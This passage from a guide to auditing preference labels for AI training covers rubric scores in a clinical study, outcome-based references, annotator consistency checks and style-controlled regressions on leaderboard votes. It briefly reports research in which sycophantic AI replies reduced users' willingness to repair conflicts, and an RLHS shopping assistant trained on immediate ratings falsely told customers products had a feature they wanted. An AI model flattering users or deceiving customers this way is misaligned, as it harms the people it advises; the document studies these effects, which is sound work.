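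An auditor can use this to assign fewer judges to clear pairs and more to close ones. The researchers estimate a saving of about a third on the prompts sorted this way. However, the language model's own style preferences may then influence which pairs get careful attention.

### Rubrics and the clinical study

With a rubric, judges score separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, instead of choosing which answer is better. This leaves less room for annotators to interpret words like "helpful" differently. The method assumes that the list of qualities is complete and that judges can score each one without being influenced by the others.

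Elhassan and colleagues used a rubric to examine preference labels from doctors and other clinicians. On the MOOVE platform, more than 730 clinicians from over 28 countries compared answers from 13 language models without knowing which model wrote which. They also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria. A score of −1 meant that an answer could mislead or left out something important, and −2 meant that it was dangerous or seriously misleading.

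The full dataset has 26,804 preferences and about 376,000 rubric scores, or roughly 14 scores for every preference. To see whether the two kinds of judgement matched, the researchers analysed 5,168 comparisons with complete data. Their published rates give this breakdown:

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Equal scores | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
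| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

The table shows that clinicians rarely preferred an answer they themselves considered worse. When their scores differed between answers, they chose the less harmful answer 93% of the time and the more accurate one 97% of the time. These results support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety.

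Ties are the problem, because in 42% of comparisons the clinician scored both answers as equally harmless but the label still marked one as better. In 19.8%, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the available safety criteria. A reward model trained on those pairs learns something other than safety, and those pairs can't be identified from the labels alone. Elhassan and colleagues suggest reversing a label when the clinician gave the rejected answer a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy. On these figures, that would change at most about 6% of labels and leave the ties unchanged.

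The agreement in the table may also be inflated, because the same clinician gave both the preference and the scores. Someone who likes an answer overall may score it higher on every criterion, which psychologists call a halo effect. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's judgements of correctness matched their judgements of overall quality almost perfectly. In the clinical data, answers that failed on accuracy or harmlessness also scored lower on every other criterion. Bad answers may really be bad in many ways, but a halo effect would produce the same pattern. Having one clinician choose between the answers and another score them would help separate the two explanations.

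### What explained the clinicians' choices

Elhassan and colleagues then fitted logistic regressions to see which properties predicted the preferred answer. They measured the fit with a pseudo-*R*², which is 0 for a model that predicts no better than chance and 1 for perfect prediction:

| Properties in the regression | Pseudo-*R*² |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
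| Refusing to answer or referring the case onward | 0.0002 |
| All of these | 0.731 |

The researchers call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features, and conclude that they explain slightly more of the preferences than safety does. But the two groups of properties overlap heavily. Their separate fits add up to 1.139, far more than the 0.731 for all the properties together. Adding the surface features to accuracy and harmlessness improves the fit by about 0.18, while adding accuracy and harmlessness to the surface features improves it by about 0.14.

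Calling completeness a surface feature is also odd in medicine, where an answer that leaves out a warning sign can be dangerous. The analysis is weak evidence of a style bias because it doesn't separate length from the other two. It does suggest that clinicians weren't penalising caution, since refusals and referrals predicted almost nothing, but both were rare.

Length does appear elsewhere in the results. Preferred answers tended to be longer, and long answers failed much more often:

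| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Failed on accuracy | 24.1% | 49.6% |
| Failed on harmlessness | 22.6% | 49.7% |
| Rank correlation between preference and accuracy | 0.62 | 0.01 |

Across models, clinicians' preferences correlated positively with accuracy for short answers but not for long ones. This would be expected if errors are harder to notice in long answers. But the number of models is small, and difficult cases probably get longer answers. Failure rates also rose with the length of the case description, from 23.7% to 38.7% for accuracy.

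The ranking of individual models deserves less weight. The most preferred model failed on harmlessness 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, but the models didn't all receive the same cases. Some had to interpret images of heart recordings, and 86.9% of those answers failed on accuracy. The study's text also mentions negative average scores among the most preferred models, but its results table doesn't show any.

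Rubric scores are also more reliable for some criteria than for others. Clinicians agreed with one another less about accuracy than about harmlessness. An auditor might expect accuracy to be more objective, so it is worth measuring agreement on every criterion before using the scores as a reference.

### Outcomes measured later

If advice is meant to help someone, the most direct reference is whether it did. Outcomes can reveal problems that nobody could see in the text. The auditor has to show that the answer caused the outcome, usually by assigning answers to people at random, and has to justify why the chosen outcome is the right one to want.

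*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, 804 participants read about a personal conflict in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each participant then saw a randomly assigned AI response, which either affirmed the writer's actions or agreed with the Reddit verdict, and answered from the writer's point of view. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with an AI model made to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

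The table gives the average ratings for the sycophantic responses relative to the others:

| | Reading about a conflict | Discussing their own |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

People gave the sycophantic answers higher immediate ratings, but those answers made them less willing to apologise or make amends after a conflict. A preference dataset built from such ratings would reward sycophantic answers despite this effect. Controlling for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI barely changed the effects, so using a different group of annotators might not remove the problem.

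The outcome is what people said they intended to do when asked just after the exchange, and some may have apologised the next day anyway. It is also unclear whether repair was the right goal. In the reading experiment, the Reddit verdict gives some reason to think it was. In the live experiment, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody independently judged who was at fault. The live experiment shows that the answers changed people's minds, but it is weaker evidence that the change was for the worse.

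Real outcomes also require large experiments to measure, because so much else influences them. Suppose good advice raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. An experiment would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, reduce the work by simulating what happens next. In one of their test settings, a shopping assistant helps a customer choose between three products. Only the assistant can see all the product details. They define the customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,000 for a suitable product when the cheapest one costs $800 gets 0.8.

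When the researchers trained the assistant on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose but utility fell below zero, meaning the simulated customers ended up worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. The researchers then changed only the timing of the feedback, so that the evaluator saw a simulated result of the purchase before judging the conversation. With this change, utility rose during training.

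The simulation can help even when its predictions are wrong. It predicts the result from the customer's choice and the facts about the products, without seeing the assistant's sales pitch, so a more persuasive pitch can't improve the predicted result of choosing a product. The training feedback came from a language model playing the customer, which limits what the results show about human annotators. But in a separate online study with people, the assistant trained with hindsight produced better outcomes and higher satisfaction.

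An auditor could adapt the method by asking annotators to choose an answer, showing them a likely result of following it, and then asking them to choose again. If many labels change, mostly in one direction, the original labels probably favour answers that raise false hopes. This works best for decisions with definite options. A simulated result of following marriage advice would mostly reflect the assumptions of whoever built the simulation.

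Developers can also look for a gap between approval and benefit in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. It compares the approval rate across all conversations with the rate for those with moderate or severe "disempowerment potential", which is roughly a risk of undermining the user's own judgement or actions. This comparison takes little effort, but the classification records a risk in the text rather than harm that occurred. Only some users leave ratings, and users choose what to talk about, so a difference in approval could have causes other than the disempowering behaviour. The study includes a similar caution about its finding that disempowerment rates and popularity tended to rise and fall together from month to month in high-risk subjects.

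### Asking the same person twice

A repeated question is the cheapest check because it doesn't require a better judge. The auditor shows an annotator the same pair again after a delay and records whether the choice is the same. Let *R* be the share of choices that the annotator repeats. If the two judgements of each pair are independent, the annotator's accuracy *t* on any standard with one right choice per pair must lie between these limits:

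$$\frac{1-\sqrt{2R-1}}{2} \;\le\; t \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2R-1}}{2}$$

An annotator who repeats 80% of choices can be at most 89% accurate, but could be only 11% accurate. Inconsistency therefore limits how accurate labels can be, but even high consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. For example, someone who always picks the longer answer will repeat every choice but be right only when the longer answer is better. If annotators remember their first choices, *R* will overstate their consistency.

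Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15–20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. With 20 repeats, an observed agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points. That is precise enough to identify annotators who choose almost at random, but not to rank the rest.

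The researchers also looked at why people change their scores, using 44 cases they found in PRISM where the same person scored an identical answer from the same model twice, at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 of these answers, mostly greetings and thanks, gave people nothing to have a preference about. In 14 cases, the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like misreadings, and only one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

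These categories depend on the researchers' own reading of each case. They counted a greeting as something people have no real preference about, so it is unsurprising that all the greetings ended up in that category. The advice that developers can leave ratings of greetings out of a preference dataset is still sound, because these ratings add noise.

Rewording a question tests an annotator's consistency more strictly than repeating it. Among the PluriHarms requests, which annotators rated from 0 to 100, the researchers found three pairs that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to one version of a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. Three pairs are too few for a general estimate, and only one researcher decided which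 requests were equivalent.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues' headline result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, but this figure calls for more caution than the repeat tests. They drew samples of five annotators and compared the samples' majority verdicts with those of the full pool. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when the samples came only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. If the 18.6% combines these two counts, removing the inconsistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts.

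The measure of inconsistency is also indirect. The researchers sorted prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. By this measure, an annotator who rates every prompt in a theme at 90 looks more consistent than one who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones. Filtering out "inconsistent" annotators could therefore remove some of the most discerning ones, and the researchers say it is unknown whether doing so improves reward models.

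A reliable panel can still give a misleading answer. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, the people who read the answers and the people who heard them were each fairly reliable as a group, but the two groups preferred the same answer on only 53 of 100 prompts, when chance would give about 50. They agreed more often where both had a clear favourite, so in some of the mismatches at least one group had only a slight preference. An auditor with only one of the panels would have seen good reliability and no sign that changing the presentation could reverse so many verdicts.

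### When one reference is the wrong goal

A single correct label makes sense only if the people who disagree with it are mistaken. Of the ten causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identified, only one is an error in an answer. Besides length and formatting, the others include unclear prompts, which played a part in 20% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2. Aesthetic taste played a part in 14% and 22%, and the level of technical detail in 10% of each. Different kinds of disagreement call for different references:

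| Source of disagreement | Example from the datasets | Suitable reference |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": one answer describes itself as a server, the other prints a database prompt | A separate judgement for each reasonable reading |
| Style | A 356-word answer and a 53-word answer about whether to give a gold or silver necklace | The share of target users who prefer each, or the developer's style rules |
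| Refusals | One answer helps to design a game about overthrowing the US government, the other declines | The developer's policy, or a vote by a representative group |
| Errors | An answer names an unsuitable algorithm for a problem in number theory | A verified answer |

When people have good reasons to prefer different answers, the auditor should compare shares instead of marking individual labels right or wrong. Suppose a representative panel splits 60 to 40 in favour of the shorter answer on each of 400 pairs. If the auditor treated the majority verdict as the correct answer, even a perfectly representative set of labels would score only 60%. The auditor should instead check whether the longer answer wins about 40% of the labels. If it wins 55%, the labels are biased towards longer answers by 15 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points if the panel's shares are accurate.

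This requires several judgements per pair, at least in the reference sample, and a decision about which disagreements are legitimate. If 40% of a panel misses a dangerous drug interaction, their votes are evidence of how easy the error is to miss, but they don't justify treating the unsafe answer as acceptable to some people.

### Experts and rubrics have style biases too

If clinicians are drawn to long, well-organised answers and MFA graduates to literary prose, an audit might only compare one group's tastes with another's. On the log-odds scale, let *s* be the extra weight that the labels give to length, and *b* the extra weight that the reference gives to it. The audit measures the difference:

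$$\text{measured bias} = s - b$$

If the labellers and the reference experts both favour long answers by 0.5, the audit measures no bias. If the experts favour them by only 0.2, the audit measures 0.3 and understates the labellers' bias. If the experts dislike long answers, with a leaning of −0.2, it measures 0.7 and overstates the bias. A finding of no bias is therefore poor evidence that the labels are sound, unless there is a separate reason to trust the reference.

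Using several references that probably err in different directions partly solves this problem. Suppose an audit finds a length bias of 0.3 relative to rubric scores from judges who probably favour long answers, and 0.7 relative to a panel of editors who probably dislike them. If those guesses are right, the true value lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Two panels with the same training would probably share the same tastes, so using both wouldn't narrow the range.

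The auditor can also test the guesses about direction by measuring how much length influences the experts' choices on pairs with verified answers, as with ordinary annotators. The effect may differ in size for essays.

Labels from people who listen to answers might provide another reference. Broukhim and colleagues found that the advantage of longer answers was about 40% larger when people read them than when they listened. They suggest that listeners' labels might help to correct text labels for length bias, but they haven't tested this. Agreement between readers and listeners was low, which suggests that listening changes more than the influence of length.

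These methods can't reveal a bias that every reference shares. If experts, lay readers and rubric scorers all mistake confidence for competence, they will agree with each other and the auditor will miss the bias. A later outcome is useful partly because it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the text, provided the auditor measures what happened rather than just asking people how they feel about it.

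### Choosing a reference

The choice depends first on what the labels should track, and then on which errors the auditor can best tolerate.

| Reference | Best suited to | Depends on | Cost | Likely error | Combine with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Specialist or literary quality | Experts noticing what others miss | High pay, and several experts per pair | Shared professional tastes | A later outcome, or a panel with different training |
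| Rubric | Medical and technical answers with known ways to fail | A complete list of criteria that judges can score separately | Many scores per preference (about 14 in the clinical study) | Halo effects and missing criteria | Preferences from different people |
| Measured outcome | Advice that leads to a decision | Random assignment and a goal worth wanting | Often hundreds or thousands of people, and a long wait | Chance, and a focus on what is easy to measure | An expert panel |
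| Simulated outcome | Choices between definite options | A realistic model of what follows | Low once built | False assumptions in the simulation | Real outcomes for a small sample |
| Spread of views in a representative sample | Style, taste and contested values | A sample that matches the target population | Several judgements per pair | Errors that most people miss | A rubric for accuracy and safety |
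| Repeated judgement | Screening any dataset for unstable labels | Enough time for annotators to forget | About 5% more labels | Misses every stable bias | Any of the other references |

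## Estimating style effects from existing labels

Answer keys, expert panels and rubrics all require new judgements. An auditor who already has a large set of preference labels can get a first estimate of style effects from the labels alone, by checking how often annotators preferred the answer with more of a given feature. Because this method has no reference standard, it can show which features are associated with being preferred, but calling any of them a bias requires further evidence.

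### Counting wins

The simplest way to estimate a style effect is to take pairs of answers that clearly differ in the feature and count how often each kind wins. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) reports such win rates for a leaderboard based on votes by users of the company's chat application. An answer 2,000 tokens (word fragments) longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. If the remaining 13% were ties, the longer answer won about 77% of the comparisons that had a winner.

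A count like this mixes up the answer with the model that wrote it. Suppose models A and B met 1,000 times, with these invented results:

| | Votes | Won by A |
|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 800 | 480 (60%) |
| B's answer is longer | 200 | 104 (52%) |

The longer answer won 576 times, a log-odds of 0.31. But A won more than half the votes even when its answer was shorter. Averaging the log-odds of the two rows, as with the verified answers, gives A a general advantage of 0.24 and leaves 0.16 for length. Nearly half of the apparent length effect came from voters liking A's answers for other reasons.

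### The regression

A Bradley-Terry regression does the same separation for every pair of models at once, and for several features of any size:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f\Big)$$

Here β is the strength of each model, *z<sub>f</sub>* is the difference between the two answers in feature *f*, and γ<sub>f</sub> is the style coefficient the auditor wants. The auditor fits this as a logistic regression with one column per model (+1 for the model on the left, −1 for the one on the right, 0 for the rest) and one column per feature. A feature can be anything measurable in both answers, including agreement with the user's beliefs or a property that software discovered automatically.

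Including the model columns changes the estimates a lot. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, ran the regression with and without them on votes from compar:IA, a French public site for comparing models. Without the columns, a one-standard-deviation difference in bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning, and a one-standard-deviation difference in average sentence length with 23.7% higher odds. With them, the figures fell to 11.0% and 2.3%. Many preference datasets don't record which model wrote which answer, so style coefficients estimated from them will include differences between models.

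### What one unit means

Twenty extra tokens double the length of a 20-token answer but hardly show in a 500-token one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which introduced this regression to Arena's leaderboard, therefore divides the difference by the sum:

$$d = \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

*d* is 0.33 for 40 tokens against 20, and 0.02 for 520 against 500. The last step rescales *d* so that one unit is one standard deviation across all the pairs. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026), which reuses the method, confirms that Arena's published coefficients apply to this rescaled difference.

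In Arena's 2025 regression, the coefficient for length is 0.238. If two models are evenly matched and their answers are alike in every other measured feature, the answer that is one unit longer wins with probability σ(0.238), or 56%. An answer that is two units longer wins with probability 62%. On Arena's rating scale, where 400 points correspond to tenfold odds, one unit of length is equivalent to about 41 points.

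The length difference that one unit represents depends on the dataset. If the standard deviation of *d* were 0.3, a 650-token answer would be one unit longer than a 350-token answer. Audits should therefore publish standard deviations along with coefficients.

The formula works less well for formatting. An answer with one bold phrase and an answer with twenty both get a *d* of 1 when compared with an answer that has none. Scale AI and Zilinskas et al. instead use plain differences, which distinguish these two cases but give twenty extra tokens the same weight in a short answer as in a long one. Coefficients from the two approaches are not comparable, even when both are per standard deviation.

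### Confidence intervals

Auditors usually estimate the uncertainty in each coefficient with the bootstrap. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original pairs, with replacement, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. They refit the regression on about 1,000 such datasets and take the range that contains the middle 95% of each coefficient's estimates.

This treats every vote as independent. If some people voted many times, the auditor should resample people, keeping each person's votes together, but compar:IA requires no account and its data has no user identifier. Zilinskas and colleagues instead resampled whole calendar weeks, which allows for changes in the models and the public over time. The interval for bold text in their formatting regression widened a little, from 16.0–22.4% to 15.2–23.6%. This suggests that changes over time add little uncertainty,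 but it does not show how much a few frequent voters might add.

Small datasets give very unstable coefficients. Huang and colleagues had people vote on chat models that AI agents had trained, in two rounds about a week apart with the same interface. The first round's regression used 795 votes and the second's 1,096:

| Feature | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) |
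| List items | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) |
| Bold text | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.16) |

An auditor with only the first round would have reported a preference for bold text and no clear preference for length. The second round alone suggests a preference for length and no clear preference for bold text. The models changed between rounds, but the intervals overlap enough that chance could explain much of the difference.

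### Arena's style and sentiment controls

In 2024, LMSYS, which then ran Arena, included four style features in its regression. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for the number of lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold elements. When the regression left out length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. When it left out the formatting features instead, the coefficient for length rose only slightly, to 0.267.

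The coefficients look small, but a model that always writes long answers collects the advantage in every comparison. These are the overall ranks of some of the models, several of which share a place:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
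| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four models that started out tied ended up to 14 places apart. The controlled ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and the tone of each answer. A language model sorted tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Length again had the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral tone and −0.043 for a negative tone, while emojis had almost no effect (−0.004). With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

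Tone looked far more important in the raw win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. For evenly matched models, the regression would predict a win rate of only about 53%, even if changing the tone from neutral to very positive moved both features by two units. Most of the raw advantage probably comes from the overall strength of the models that write cheerfully, or from the length and formatting of their answers.

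Tone can also be confounded with correctness. One of LMArena's examples of a negative tone is an answer to a riddle about how many sisters Sally has. The answer scolds the user for including a needless detail and then gives seven, when the right number is one. A voter who rejected it could have been reacting to the tone or the mistake.

### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's users vote in the middle of their own conversations, comparing the model they are already using with another chosen at random. The regression therefore includes a term for which model was already in use, as well as terms for differences in length, number of Markdown elements and loading time. All three style features were associated with winning. Controlling for all three moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

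Controlling for formatting alone moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth place to fifth. Its API often returned answers without Markdown, so its low initial rank was partly due to a technical setting.

Surprisingly, users preferred answers that took longer to load. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, suggest the opposite, that people may find fast answers more fluent or reliable. Scale AI suggests that users unconsciously read a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But models that reason at length before answering are slower, and in Scale AI's data the reasoning versions of Claude did better than the ordinary ones on difficult prompts. Users may therefore have preferred the slower answers because the extra reasoning improved them. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh, and some of that drop could come from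 penalizing the model for better answers.

### compar:IA

Zilinskas and colleagues analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models. They measured only the text visible when the user voted, because 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, and measuring those in full would attribute votes to text the user had not yet read.

They added the features in stages. The table shows the change in the odds of winning for each standard deviation:

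| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

The last column uses slightly fewer votes because some language measures were missing. Variety of vocabulary is the share of different words within a moving window of 50 tokens, and it is almost unrelated to total length. It had the largest positive coefficient, and neither Arena nor Scale AI controls for it. The coefficient might reflect a taste for varied prose, but answers that use more specific terms would also score higher on this measure.

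The average increase of 8.3% in the odds turns an even chance into 52%. The increase was 44.6% for answers shorter than the median but only 6.3% for longer ones, as one would expect if extra length helps short answers most.

The association with bold text was 15.8% when users voted after one message but only 3.1% when they voted after two or more. Users chose whether to continue, so this difference doesn't show that reading more made them give formatting less weight.

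When the regression included every feature, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

### Labels with little or no length effect

People do not always prefer longer answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found no discernible difference in average length between the answers that people preferred and those they rejected. All the answers came from one small model, Alpaca-7B, so differences between models could not create a false length effect. However, the researchers capped every answer at 128 tokens, which left little room for a length preference to appear and makes the result a poor guide to labels on answers of 500 or 1,000 tokens.

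Evidence from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences is less direct. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that length, refusals, toxicity and similarity to the prompt had only weak individual effects in reward models trained on the data, though combinations of them mattered.

An interval is as necessary for a coefficient near zero as for a large one. The first-round length estimate from Huang and colleagues was compatible with both no effect and an effect 1.5 times as large as Arena's. An auditor can rule out a length effect large enough to matter only if the whole interval lies below that size.

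### What the coefficient does not prove

A positive coefficient for length could mean that people overrate long answers, or that long answers are better. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question where one answer is longer because it explains its steps, which also makes it more useful. The model columns don't remove this problem, because they adjust only for each model's average quality, and the quality of a model's answers varies.

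Controlling for style can remove real quality from the ranking. One of the models in the study by Huang and colleagues received user votes between rounds and was trained further. Its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and its gap to a reference model shrank from 207 points to 35, even with length and formatting controlled. The longer answers probably included content that the shorter ones left out. A regression can't measure how much of the length coefficient is due to that content.

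Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with capability benchmarks that don't use votes. If style control removed mostly bias, the controlled rankings should have matched the benchmarks better than the raw ranking did. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 with formatting controlled and 0.635 with every feature controlled. Formatting control lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks they tested, but every interval for the change included zero. GPT-5.3, one of the models whose rank changed most, was not among the 38.

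These benchmarks mostly test knowledge, mathematics and code, so they can't establish whether people overrate bold text in career advice. But their results are evidence against treating a style-controlled ranking as a ranking by substance. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side. Preferring the controlled ranking because the expected model ranks first would be circular.

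### Adding a quality score

If the auditor has an independent measure of each answer's quality, the regression can include it:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f + \alpha\,(q_A - q_B)\Big)$$

Here *q* could be verified correctness or an expert's score. The style coefficient then compares answers of equal measured quality.

An invented example shows how much this can change. Take 1,000 pairs from evenly matched models, each with one right answer, which is the longer one in 700 pairs. Suppose correctness contributes 1.0 to the log-odds of a vote and length only 0.1. The longer answer wins 75% of the time when it is right and 29% when it is wrong, which makes 61% overall. The length coefficient the auditor gets depends on how accurately the pairs are marked for correctness:

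| Information about correctness | Estimated length effect |
|---|---|
| None | 0.46 |
| Right for a random 80% of pairs | 0.36 |
| Right for 95% | 0.19 |
| Right for all | 0.10 |

Without any information about correctness, the estimate is more than four times the true value. With correctness marks that are 95% accurate, it is still almost twice the true value. Controlling for a rough quality score therefore removes only part of the confounding, and any effect that remains may still mostly reflect quality.

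It also matters who gave the scores. When the same clinician gave both the preference and the scores, as in the study by Elhassan and colleagues, liking an answer's style could have raised its scores through a halo effect, and the regression would then attribute that effect to quality. Scores from people who can't judge accuracy won't help much either. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short. It also found that scoring accuracy and other qualities separately made language models' evaluations more accurate on facts, but did not significantly improve those of crowd workers.

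Even a perfectly accurate correctness score omits completeness, clarity and fit to the user's needs, all of which can vary with length. After controlling for correctness, the length coefficient still combines the effect of length with the effects of any quality differences the score missed.

### Signs of trouble

An average style effect can hide opposite effects in different tasks. On compar:IA, code blocks had almost no effect on a response's odds of winning overall (+0.8%), but they were associated with higher odds in coding requests (+13.1%) and lower odds in writing requests (−6.1%). The researchers sorted the requests with unvalidated keyword rules, so the exact figures are tentative. Still, the pattern is plausible and suggests that voters reward formatting where it suits the task. Subtracting the average effect from every vote would correct the coding votes too little and the writing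 votes in the wrong direction.

When features nearly always occur together, the regression has to divide their shared effect between them, and small changes in the data or the list of features can shift the division. On compar:IA, the coefficient for lists fell from 16.8% to 1.7% as other features were added to the regression. The remedy is to fit each feature alone and then with the others, and to report the combined effect of any group whose members can't be separated. A feature may also depend on another by definition. The simple share of different words in an answer had a coefficient of −26.3%, but that share falls automatically as a text gets longer, so the coefficient isn't evidence that people dislike a varied vocabulary.

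The most serious shortage is of pairs in which style and quality favor different answers. In the invented example, the longer answer was wrong in 300 of the 1,000 pairs, and with perfect marks the length estimate has a margin of error of about 0.15. If the longer answer had been wrong in only 30, the margin would be 0.40, too wide to detect an effect of 0.1. The auditor can't identify this shortage from the total number of labels, and should count these pairs before fitting anything. With only 30 such pairs, collecting another 1,000 labels in the same proportions would cut the margin to 0.28, while adding just 50 pairs in which the longer answer is wrong would cut it to 0.25.

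## Experiments that change only the style of an answer

To test the effect of a style feature, an auditor can make two versions of one answer, called a counterfactual pair, and ask people which they prefer. The versions have the same content, but one has more headings, jargon or confidence. Such an experiment, unlike a regression on existing votes, can separate the feature from much of what usually accompanies it, because the auditor decides which answers have the feature.

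### From a feature to a skew rate

An experiment needs a narrow definition of the style feature it changes. "Confidence", for example, could mean fewer hedges ("may", "possibly") or more boosters ("clearly", "definitely"). *Style over Substance? Linguistic Bias in LLM-based Peer Review* (2026) separates the two in language models' reviews of 504 scientific papers. When the researchers added hedges to confident rewrites and left the boosters in, all three models gave lower scores. The same edits would work in a test with people.

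The next step is to rewrite the answers. When a feature depends on particular words, the safest method is to swap those words by rule. *Critical or Compliant?*, discussed below, varies tone this way and checks that the edits don't change the length. Changing lists, length or jargon requires freer rewriting, which auditors usually do with a language model instructed to change nothing else.

Language models don't reliably follow that instruction, so the auditor has to check both that the feature changed and that the content didn't. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how language models distort certainty when they rewrite text, showed people two versions of a scientific claim in random order and asked which sounded more confident. An auditor testing the effect of lists could ask the same question to find out whether the rewriter also made the answer sound more confident. To check the content,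 the auditor can list the factual claims in each version and discard any pair in which a claim was added, removed or changed.

Annotators then see the prompt and both versions in random order, without learning which feature is under test. The skew rate summarises their choices:

$$\text{skew rate} = \frac{\text{pairs won by the version with more of the feature}}{\text{pairs with a winner}}$$

A skew rate of 50% means that annotators favor neither version overall. The auditor should also report ties, because the rate excludes them. If 60 of 100 pairs are tied and the rest split 30 to 10, the skew rate is 75%, even though most judgements found no difference. The rate also depends on whether it counts single votes or majorities. If each annotator independently picks the version with lists 60% of the time, a majority of three will pick it about 65% of the time.

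### Why one rewrite is not enough

Comparing an original answer with its rewrite mixes the effect of the style feature with the effect of being rewritten, because a language model also tidies whatever it rewrites.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this with a feature that shouldn't matter at all, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, had GPT-4o change the opening, and scored every version with a reward model. One review, with typos in 30% of its words, gave these scores:

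| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

GPT-4o corrected the typos without being asked, so when the original is compared with the rewrite, starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by 2.0 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct difference of zero. Across the whole set, the error from a single rewrite grew as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

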